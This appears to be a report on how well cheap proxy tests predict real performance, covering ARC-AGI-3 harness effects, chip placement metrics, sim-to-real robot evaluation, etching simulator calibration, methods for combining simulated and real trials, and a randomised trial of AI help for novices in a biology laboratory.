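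Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Within months, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The latest scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. An alternative, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, and a news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

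| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning affected its scores far more than letting it reason for longer. With the adapter, which kept its reasoning, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting, even with extended reasoning off, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't have to work everything out again. Measuring the budget only in dollars would not have shown the effect of keeping the reasoning.

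OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers answer that a common set-up without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

A common harness is a reasonable way to rank models, although it may suit some better than others. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the roughly 500 members of the public tested by ARC Prize could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. A company that wants an agent for its laboratory would also use any available memory features, so the adapter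 score is closer to the performance it would get.

These results are strong evidence that the best models can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small games with deterministic mechanics and definite goals. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence. A real etching machine drifts and gives noisy readings, and an engineer working on one has no guarantee that a solution exists.

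### Whether scores rise together

If one general ability explained success on different tests, models that do well on one test should do well on others, and they usually do. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts another perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. At 0.73, one score accounts for about half of the variation in another (0.73² = 0.53).

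In the simplest theory of general ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) includes among the models it compares, a model's result on question j is

result = λⱼg + εⱼ

Here g is the model's general ability, λⱼ is how strongly the question depends on it, and εⱼ covers everything specific to that question. Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests.

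But a strong common factor could appear without a general ability, because newer models tend to be larger and to have more training of every kind, which improves separate skills together. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) combined many tests into one measure of capability and found that this measure correlated at 0.88 with release date across 757 models. If two otherwise unrelated skills each followed release date that closely, they would correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, higher than the average that Ilić and Gignac found. Individual tests are noisier than a combined measure, so release date probably doesn't explain all of the agreement, but it could explain much of it. A better comparison would use models of similar age and size. *The Price of Intelligence* looked at what remains after accounting for overall capability, but too few models had taken the same tests to settle whether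 capability is one thing or several.

Exceptions are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. It required at least five models for each pair of tests, and with only five, the true correlation could be almost anything. A high correlation can also mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found a few pairs of tests that ranked models similarly overall, even though the answers to individual questions fitted two separate traits better than one.

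Two tests can rank models similarly even when a model's scores on them differ greatly. Since early October 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed nine models with scores on both ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, and its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, a set of fixed visual puzzles. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.88. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles but 5.81% on the games, while the top four models scored more than 90% on both. Someone who knew only the puzzle scores and the correlation could guess that Flash would trail the leaders on the games, but not by how much.

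That score is also puzzling given Lorup's results, in which the same version of Flash solved 57 of 84 hard problems in Openhagen Worlds. Both tests require an agent to discover hidden rules by experiment. Openhagen Worlds lists the possible actions and defines success, whereas ARC-AGI-3 leaves the agent to discover both. Flash may be good at solving well-defined problems but poor at working out the goal and possible actions for itself. Its budget and harness also differed between the tests, so part of the gap may not reflect ability.

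Scores also differ greatly between the families in Openhagen Worlds, as they did between ARIA's invented sciences. Under the tight limit, Flash solved more than 90% of problems in some families at the first hard level. In three other families, including circuit faults, it solved at most 12 of 133 across all the hard levels.

*Toward Engineering AGI*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, provides the best evidence about engineering. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, building structures and digital hardware. A model might have to design a controller that keeps a tank at a steady temperature. The tasks have no single correct design, so a program simulates the proposed one and checks whether it meets the requirements. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 three times on each task. The best, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time.

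| Field | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All fields | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| Robotics | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| Signal processing | 41.2% | 33.3% |
| Digital hardware | 20.5% | 41.0% |
| Structures | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| Analog circuits | 0% | 0% |

o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model from the same company, have similar overall scores, but o4-mini passed twice as often in digital hardware and o3 did much better in robotics. A company that needed help with chips would have chosen badly by picking the model with the higher average. Each field has only 5 to 18 tasks, so some of these differences are probably luck. None of the 12 models passed any of the five analog tasks. Newer models are much better at analog work, as the amplifier layouts in ICLayout-Bench show, so the fields in which models are strong can change within a year.

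Averages also hide inconsistency across repeated attempts. Guo and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 passed all three attempts on 62% of the tasks it passed at least once. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share was 20%. An engineer can more easily work around an agent that always fails at analog circuits than one that fails unpredictably.

Unlike the hidden-rule tests, EngDesign rewards textbook knowledge. A model could score well on either EngDesign or ARC-AGI-3 and badly on the other without either score being wrong. Someone predicting how an agent would perform in a chip factory probably needs both kinds of test, and should look at the separate scores rather than their average.

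### Whether to publish discovery tests

Anyone can check the quality of a published test. Shetty and Braga-Neto could find the faulty worlds in DiscoverPhysics only because the designers had released them. Lorup cites their finding and describes a filter in Openhagen Worlds that rejects problems whose answers the allowed experiments can't determine. Regular scores from a trusted test also help people outside AI companies follow and forecast progress. Few of them would have known in spring 2026 that agents were close to mastering unfamiliar games.

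The first of two objections is that developers will train on the test and ruin it as a measure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles can become vulnerable to this as training data expands to target them. Published games are easier to prepare for than withheld ones. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho solved all the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. The best official score on the withheld games at the time was about 30%.

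The other objection is that a good discovery test speeds up AI development. It gives developers a clear target and an automatic reward for skills, such as independent experimentation, that could be dangerous if AI systems gain them before adequate safeguards exist. For both reasons, some designers have kept their tests private and released only the scores.

Others publish because they want faster progress. Ghugare and colleagues hope that BuilderBench will encourage research into agents that learn by exploring. ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million in 2026, and its winning entries are open source. According to Faisal, the top score in its fixed-puzzle contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Lorup built Openhagen Worlds as a training ground first and offers it to companies under licence.

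The weight of the second objection depends on whether training on such tests makes agents better at other work. It mostly didn't in Lorup's reinforcement-learning experiment, but that experiment used one small model and a few hours of training. Lorup also mentions gains on held-out laboratory tasks after training that included larger simulated projects, but hasn't yet given figures. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. The system never trained on the test games, and Frieder credits many separate improvements in software, memory and training rather than one breakthrough. Some of these, such as recording which hypotheses an agent has ruled out, would presumably also help agents with real experiments.

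Large developers can also write their own training worlds, so withholding one test would probably slow them only a little. Contamination seems the more immediate problem, and designers can reduce it without keeping the whole test secret. Lorup publishes 48 sample problems and runs a service that scores any model on the easier levels without revealing the answers. But a licensee could still train on thousands of similar problems from the same families before taking the test, so a score means little unless the model's owner discloses that training.

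Even secret problems can leak, because an examiner testing a commercial model usually has to send each problem to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle keep a copy. The safest test therefore uses a new family of problems, written after the model's training has ended and used only once. Creating one takes a lot of work, because each family needs its own generator, verifier and scripted solver, and Ghugare and colleagues say that even new block structures worth solving are hard to invent.

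## How well cheap scores predict real results

Keeping a test secret protects it from memorisation, but the test can still be a poor guide to performance on the real job. To check how good a guide it is, researchers have to measure the same systems on both the proxy task and the real job, then compare the results. They have done this most often for chip placement and robots.

### Wirelength and the finished layout

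Wirelength is the usual proxy score for a chip placement, but chip companies care about speed, power and area. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested whether wirelength predicts these three. They ran six AI-based placement methods on ChiPBench, their set of 20 circuits. The methods positioned only the macros, and OpenROAD finished every layout.

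Macro wirelength takes the least compute because it covers only the macros, and it is available immediately. The full wirelength estimate is available only after software has placed the small cells too, and the real length of wire is known only after routing. The last score is total lateness, which engineers call total negative slack. It adds up the time by which signals miss their deadlines. The table gives averages relative to OpenROAD's own macro placer, which scores 1.00 on every measure, and lower scores are better.

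| Method | Macro wirelength | Full wirelength | Routed wire | Total lateness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

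The full wirelength estimate ranks the six methods in nearly the same order as routed wirelength does, but it doesn't predict timing. AutoDMP had the least wire but the most lateness, and the reverse was true of MaskPlace. Macro wirelength doesn't predict even routed wirelength, since WireMask-EA cut macro wirelength by 35% but ended up with 10% more routed wire than OpenROAD.

On one version of a processor called Ariane, AutoDMP used 17% less wire than OpenROAD but had 3.2 times the total lateness. MaskPlace used 15% more wire and had 59% less lateness. A placer can save a lot of wire on thousands of unimportant connections while lengthening one on the slowest path. Wang and colleagues also found that the layout software had added fewer buffers (cells that strengthen a signal on a long wire) to AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left signals late.

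The averages rest on less evidence than the number of circuits suggests, because only eight of the 20 circuits contain macros for the methods to place, and one circuit with bad timing can change an average a lot. Still, wirelength and timing also disagreed when two of the methods placed the small cells instead. DREAMPlace's wirelength estimate was 2% better than OpenROAD's, but its total lateness was 4.7 times as large. A good wirelength on the small adder is therefore decent evidence that an agent can save wire, but weak evidence that it could make a large chip fast.

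### The dispute over Google's placement method

In 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could place a chip's macros in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts were as good as those of human engineers, or better, on every key measure. The program learns by lowering a proxy cost, which in the version that outsiders later tested was

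proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and congestion how crowded the wiring is likely to be.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the result and concluded that simulated annealing and human engineers did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the published method. They said the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips first. The critics had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on circuits unlike modern chips.

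Cheng's team answered most of this in a revision from late 2025. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice the recommended amount, and added circuits in a 7-nanometre technology. They still had half as many experience collectors as Google, but cite Google's engineers to argue that this slows training without making the result worse. They compared the methods on nine cases, covering three processor designs in each of three technologies. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's model in six cases and used less wire in seven. By the published figures, Google's model had less total lateness in five cases (six according to the text). Annealing therefore did better on the measures that take little computation, while the two methods were about even on timing.

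The most extreme of the nine cases is a four-core processor called BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre technology.

| Placement by | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 |
| Google's model, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 |
| Google's model, no pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 |
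| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 |

Ranking the methods by proxy cost almost exactly reverses their ranking by timing. The human expert had the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst timing. The reversal didn't hold on the same processor at 7 nanometres, where annealing had the lowest proxy cost and much less lateness than Google's model.

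Cheng and colleagues also took 30 placements of the Ariane processor, all produced by Google's method, and checked whether a lower proxy cost went with a better final layout. Their reported Kendall correlations mean that, for two placements picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost had less routed wire about 70% of the time, used less power 66% of the time, and had less total lateness 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All 30 placements had fairly low proxy costs, so the agreement might be better across a wider range that included bad ones, but a designer choosing among several decent placements is working within this narrow range.

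Proxy scores predict final results poorly partly because the final results vary from run to run. Three training runs with the same random seed on the same design gave proxy costs between 0.953 and 0.965, and total lateness of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds. No proxy score could have reliably predicted those differences, and a comparison based on one run per method can easily rank the wrong method first.

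It is still unclear whether Google's method is better than rival methods on Google's own chips, because the data from those chips aren't public. Goldie and colleagues point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used the method in chips it has made. This is good evidence that the layouts were fit to manufacture, but it can't show that another method would have done worse, because nobody makes the same chip with each method's layout to compare them.

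### Placement studies from 2026

Recent studies mostly find that macro wirelength is a poor predictor of final results. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compared four versions of one placement system and found that versions with shorter macro wirelength tended to need more routed wire. The rank correlation was −0.47, with a 95% range of −0.69 to −0.21. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures give the same order and −1 if they give opposite orders.) The wirelength estimate was a better predictor after a conventional program had refined the placement and placed the small cells, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 within each circuit.

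To tell whether two measures of wire agree, researchers need to compare different placements of the same circuit. A large circuit has more of every kind of wire than a small one, so almost any two measures will seem to agree if all circuits are put into one graph. *EGGPlacer* compared placements within each circuit, but it tested variants of only one system.

*MacroAgent* (2026) is a counterexample on timing. It used a language-model agent to design algorithms that refine macro positions. Its layouts had less routed wire than an older method's on all five test circuits, and on average 68% less total lateness than DREAMPlace's. This doesn't contradict ChiPBench, because an arrangement that keeps connected blocks together can shorten the wire and improve timing at once. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) even reports shorter routed wire from a system that never tried to minimise it. Problems arise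 when a program optimises hard for wirelength alone and sacrifices something the score doesn't measure. Macro placement also matters more on some chips than others. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* gained less on two designs where macros filled only 31% and 14% of the area, because the later software had more room to repair a mediocre placement.

*See it to Place it* (2026) defends wirelength on the grounds that long wires are a physical cause of delay and power use, and that final timing depends on what later tools do as well as on the quality of the placement. Many academic test circuits also lack the files needed to calculate timing. These are good reasons to use wirelength during a search, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. *DiversePlace* (2026) suggests a sensible compromise, in which the placer keeps several clearly different layouts with competitive wirelengths, and the final choice is made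 in later stages that take more computation.

None of these studies measured a physical chip. In this field, "ground truth" means the timing and power that software calculates for a finished layout. Those figures depend on models of the transistors and wires, and a real chip also varies with temperature, voltage and small manufacturing differences. Two of the three technologies in Cheng's comparison are academic models that no factory uses to make chips. Companies trust the commercial versions of this software enough to risk tens of millions of dollars on a set of masks, so the software probably predicts a real chip's behavior much more reliably than wirelength predicts timing, but the evidence above covers only the link between wirelength and timing.

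### The same robot policies in simulation and on hardware

Robot researchers can check a simulator against reality more directly, because a robot arm is cheap compared with a chip. They run the same control policy (a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements) in the simulator and on a real robot.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two real robots and their tasks. The designers replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated arm until it followed the same path as the real one. They also pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Over more than 1,500 paired trials, success in simulation closely matched success in reality. On the tasks for one of the robots, the average correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.92. A test that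 takes even less work to run, which measures how well a policy reproduces recorded human movements, had a correlation of only 0.31.

The same paper defines a measure of ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the other policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in success among them, and then averages over all policies:

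rank error = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| (counting only pairs i, j in the wrong order)

Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 60% and 20% of the time on the real robot. A simulator that swaps the first two has a rank error of (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7 points, while one that swaps the last two has an error of (0 + 40 + 40)/3 = 26.7 points. Ordinary rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although the second mistake is much worse. SIMPLER's average rank error was 5.6 points.

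Later results have been less favourable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real arm, with changes to the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The table shows averages over these kinds of change. The last row is for policies given brief additional training in the REALM simulator before testing.

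| Simulator | Rank correlation | Correlation of success rates | Rank error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 12.8 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 6.0 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| REALM, after practice | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.5 |

Differences in the policies and robots tested may help explain why SIMPLER's correlation was 0.92 in a 2024 study and 0.40 in a 2026 study. The six policies in the 2024 study included three snapshots of one model, taken at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Any reasonable simulator should rank those three correctly. The 2026 study used five finished policies and a different real robot. A correlation depends on both the simulator and the group of policies tested, and it rises when the group includes some obvious failures.

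The real results are noisy too. Each policy had five real trials per task for each kind of change, or 45 over the nine tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. When two policies' success rates are that close, the simulator may rank them correctly even if the real trials rank them the other way.

A policy trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator merely because the images look strange, and brief practice helped by removing that handicap. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with real results. With 20, the policies seem to have overfitted to the simulator, and their sensitivity to the different kinds of change matched reality worse than with no practice. Some policies scored lower on some tasks after practice, even though the scores became more accurate overall. The figures in the last row are probably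 a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the simulator and the amount of practice using the same real trials against which they measured accuracy.

Other recent simulators report higher correlations.

- *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials from other researchers' robots. For opening and closing things it had fewer real trials and much less certain results.
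- *WorldComposer* (2026) found 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. It combined several levels of difficulty in one graph, so some of the agreement may simply reflect that hard conditions are hard everywhere, as with large and small circuits.
- *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested soft toys and rope, which are difficult to simulate. When one policy's real success at packing toys peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and fell by 7,000, its simulated success did the same.

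Many simulated tests have had little or no checking of this kind. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and the third failed in both. Suppose a general-purpose language model controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, but nobody had tried it on a matching real one. The correlations above couldn't show how well it would do there, because they come from robot arms working at tables, controlled by policies trained on robot data. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, and different simulator errors might help or hurt a language model. The 60% would be a fair measure of skill in that simulator, within about 10 percentage points because of chance, but at most weak evidence of how the model would perform on a real humanoid.

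### The right order with the wrong success rates

*DREAM* (2026) rebuilds a robot's actual surroundings in simulation. It compared three policies on two tasks, and the simulator ranked them correctly both times, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Three policies can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would get both tasks right only once in 36 tries. This makes the result decent evidence that the simulator can rank policies. But its success rates were clearly too low, falling 7 to 14 points below the real ones in every case but one.

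A simulator can also estimate success rates fairly closely but rank the policies wrongly. Suppose two policies succeed 60% and 50% of the time in reality, and 54% and 56% in simulation. The simulator gets the average right and is within 6 points on each policy, but it ranks the worse policy first. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports both a correlation and a rank error for this reason. A constant bias would affect neither measure. If every simulated score were exactly 30 points too low, the correlation would still be 1 and the rank error 0.

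A correct ranking is enough to choose between two agents, but deciding whether to let an agent near a production line requires knowing its success rate, because even the best of several agents may be far too unreliable. Most published comparisons are better at ranking agents than at estimating their success rates, partly because they include few real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025) ran 20 real trials per policy in each environment, which is enough to separate a good policy from a bad one. But a policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

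### Fitting an etching simulator to real cross-sections

Recent work in manufacturing has tried to make the simulator itself more accurate. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, studied the Bosch process, which digs deep trenches in silicon by alternately etching it and coating the trench walls with a protective film. To see the result, an engineer has to cut the wafer and photograph the trench from the side with an electron microscope, so measurements are expensive and few.

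The team used ViennaPS, a free simulator. An engineer sets the gas flows, pressure and power on the real machine, but the simulator's inputs are the numbers of ions and other particles that reach the silicon, which nobody can read off the machine. There are eight of these inputs, two for each stage of the process. The researchers searched for the values that made the simulated depth and wall angle match 12 real trenches, then used those values to predict the depth and wall angle of eight trenches they had kept aside. They did the same for a second recipe. The table shows the average error on the trenches kept aside.

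| | Depth error before | Depth error after | Angle error before | Angle error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipe | 85.4% | 2.5% | 6.1° | 0.9° |
| Second recipe | 81.7% | 0.8% | 4.5° | 0.8° |

About ten real cross-sections were enough in a separate experiment on the first recipe, where the average depth error was 4.3 micrometres with six, 0.6 with ten and 0.5 with 14. A language model helped with the search by using the remaining errors to suggest which particle flows to change. After ten rounds, the combined error on the fitted trenches was 0.40 with the full method and 1.86 with random changes alone.

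The improvement is real, but the starting point was so poor that almost any use of the measurements would have beaten it. The trenches differ only in the number of etching cycles and the width of the opening. Jia and colleagues list every measurement for the first recipe, so a reader can try a simpler method, which estimates a trench's depth from a straight line through the two fitted trenches with the same number of cycles and the nearest widths. This predicts the eight remaining depths with an average error of about 0.5 micrometres, compared with 0.8 for the calibrated simulator in the main experiment.

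A simulator should be most useful where a straight line can't be drawn, such as for a new pressure or gas flow. The study didn't test this, because it fitted the simulator to each recipe separately and made predictions only for those recipes. A process engineer, or an agent playing a game like Lam's, spends most of the time changing the recipe. Even if the simulator is accurate, a proxy task also needs agents' scores in it to predict how they do on the etching machine, and nobody has yet compared the two.

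Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, expect chip development in general to move this way, with most exploration done in software and a few real wafers reserved for calibration and checking. That raises the practical question of how to combine the software results with those from real wafers.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

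One simple method uses the simulator for the bulk of the trials and a small set of paired trials to correct its bias. In a paired trial, the same agent faces the same starting conditions once in simulation and once in reality. The estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between the real and simulated results of the pairs:

estimate = S̄ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)

S̄ is the average of N simulated trials, and Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the real and simulated results of the i-th of n pairs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 52% of the time in reality and 68% in simulation. The simulator overstates success by 16 points, so the estimate is 70% + (52% − 68%) = 54%. Equivalently, the 50 pairs were slightly harder than usual, since the agent succeeded in 68% of them in simulation instead of 70%, so the estimate adds 2 points to the real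 result of 52%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, as long as the pairs are a random sample of the conditions of interest. A bad simulator only makes it less precise. If the 1,000 trials are separate from the 50 pairs,

variance = σ_S²/N + σ_D²/n

Here σ_S² is the variance of a single simulated result and σ_D² is the variance of the difference Rᵢ − Sᵢ. The first term is tiny when there are many simulated trials. With 1,000 trials, it is 0.7 × 0.3/1,000 ≈ 0.0002. The second term depends on how often the two results in a pair differ. When each result is either success or failure, σ_D² is the share of pairs that differ minus the square of the average difference, which is 0.16² here. The agent succeeded 34 times in simulation and 26 times in reality, so at least eight of the 50 pairs must differ.

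| Pairs that differ, out of 50 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5.4 points |
| 12 | 6.7 points |
| 14 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 8.8 points |
| Real trials alone, no simulation | 7.1 points |

If the real and simulated results differ in eight pairs, combining them gives an estimate as precise as 86 real trials would, which saves 36 trials. With 12 differing pairs, it saves only about five. With 14 or more, the combined estimate is less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone. When N is large, simulated trials improve the estimate only if the correlation between the real and simulated results of a pair exceeds σ_S/(2σ_R), where σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of a simulated and a real result. This threshold is about one half if the two success rates are similar.

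The high correlations in the robot studies aren't enough to meet this condition, because they compare average success across different policies. The condition is that a given policy fails from the same starting positions in simulation and in reality. A simulator could rank ten policies perfectly and still not predict which of a policy's attempts will fail.

A small change removes the risk of doing worse. The tester multiplies the simulator's contribution by a weight λ:

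estimate = R̄ + λ(S̄ − S̄ₚ)

R̄ and S̄ₚ are the real and simulated averages of the pairs. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight for large N is ρσ_R/σ_S, where ρ is the correlation within pairs, and it reduces the variance of the real trials by a factor of 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts the number of real trials needed by about half, and one of 0.5 by a quarter. This version also works when the cheap score is in different units, such as metres of wire instead of nanoseconds of delay. It doesn't help much there. If wirelength and lateness had a correlation of 0.1, the saving would be 1%. (The tester has to estimate λ from the pairs, which costs some precision when there are only a few.)

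Whether a simulator saves money depends on what it costs and what the real trials cost. At Lam's prices for etching, avoiding 36 real experiments saves $36,000, so a simulator that cost $100,000 to set up would pay for itself on the third test of this size. If a robot arm can repeat a task all day for a few dollars, an expensive simulator may never pay for itself, and the team might as well run the real trials.

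Using the same real trials to fit the simulator and to measure its bias would make the correction unreliable, because the simulator will look more accurate on trials it has been fitted to. A correction measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. In *DREAM*, most policies scored 7 to 14 points higher in reality than in simulation, but one did equally badly in both. Adding 10 points to that policy's simulation score would have overrated it, so each new agent needs some real trials of its own.

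## What trials with real materials and machines show

Correcting a simulated score takes at least a few real trials, but researchers have published few trials in which language models do laboratory or workshop tasks or help people do them. In the largest, a randomised trial, novices did hands-on biology, and some of them could consult AI models that had already beaten specialists on written biology questions.

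### Novices in a laboratory, with and without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks model reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, so the result bears on whether AI could help people misuse biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

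Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks, which was the trial's main outcome measure. The table compares these results with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, and with what biology specialists and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Share finishing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
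| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, from about 7% of participants to 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight harm, no effect or a doubling, but not with the fivefold or tenfold gain that would worry people most.

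The clearest sign of a benefit came in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and the probability that at least one of four independent tests would show a gap this unlikely by chance is about 22%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner.

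The same models looked much stronger on written tests. One of the trial's organisers reports, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices can also benefit from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and better than experts on three of the four that had expert scores. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so some of their ability is lost when a novice asks the questions.

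### Where the novices went wrong

Manual skill probably explains part of the gap between the written scores and the laboratory result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

But many participants failed before manual skill mattered. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, assembling DNA, which starts with a planning step that needs only a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several things and then used the wrong ones.

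| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people failed because their plans were wrong, and another 17 failed with a plan that could have worked. Among those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with a workable plan, because people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. Even so, much of the apparent lack of manual skill was a planning problem that a cheap test could have caught.

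The existing written tests missed it partly because experts wrote the questions. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on poor prompts than 2026 models do, and that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit. A better proxy task would use questions written by real novices, and it would cost little more than the existing tests.

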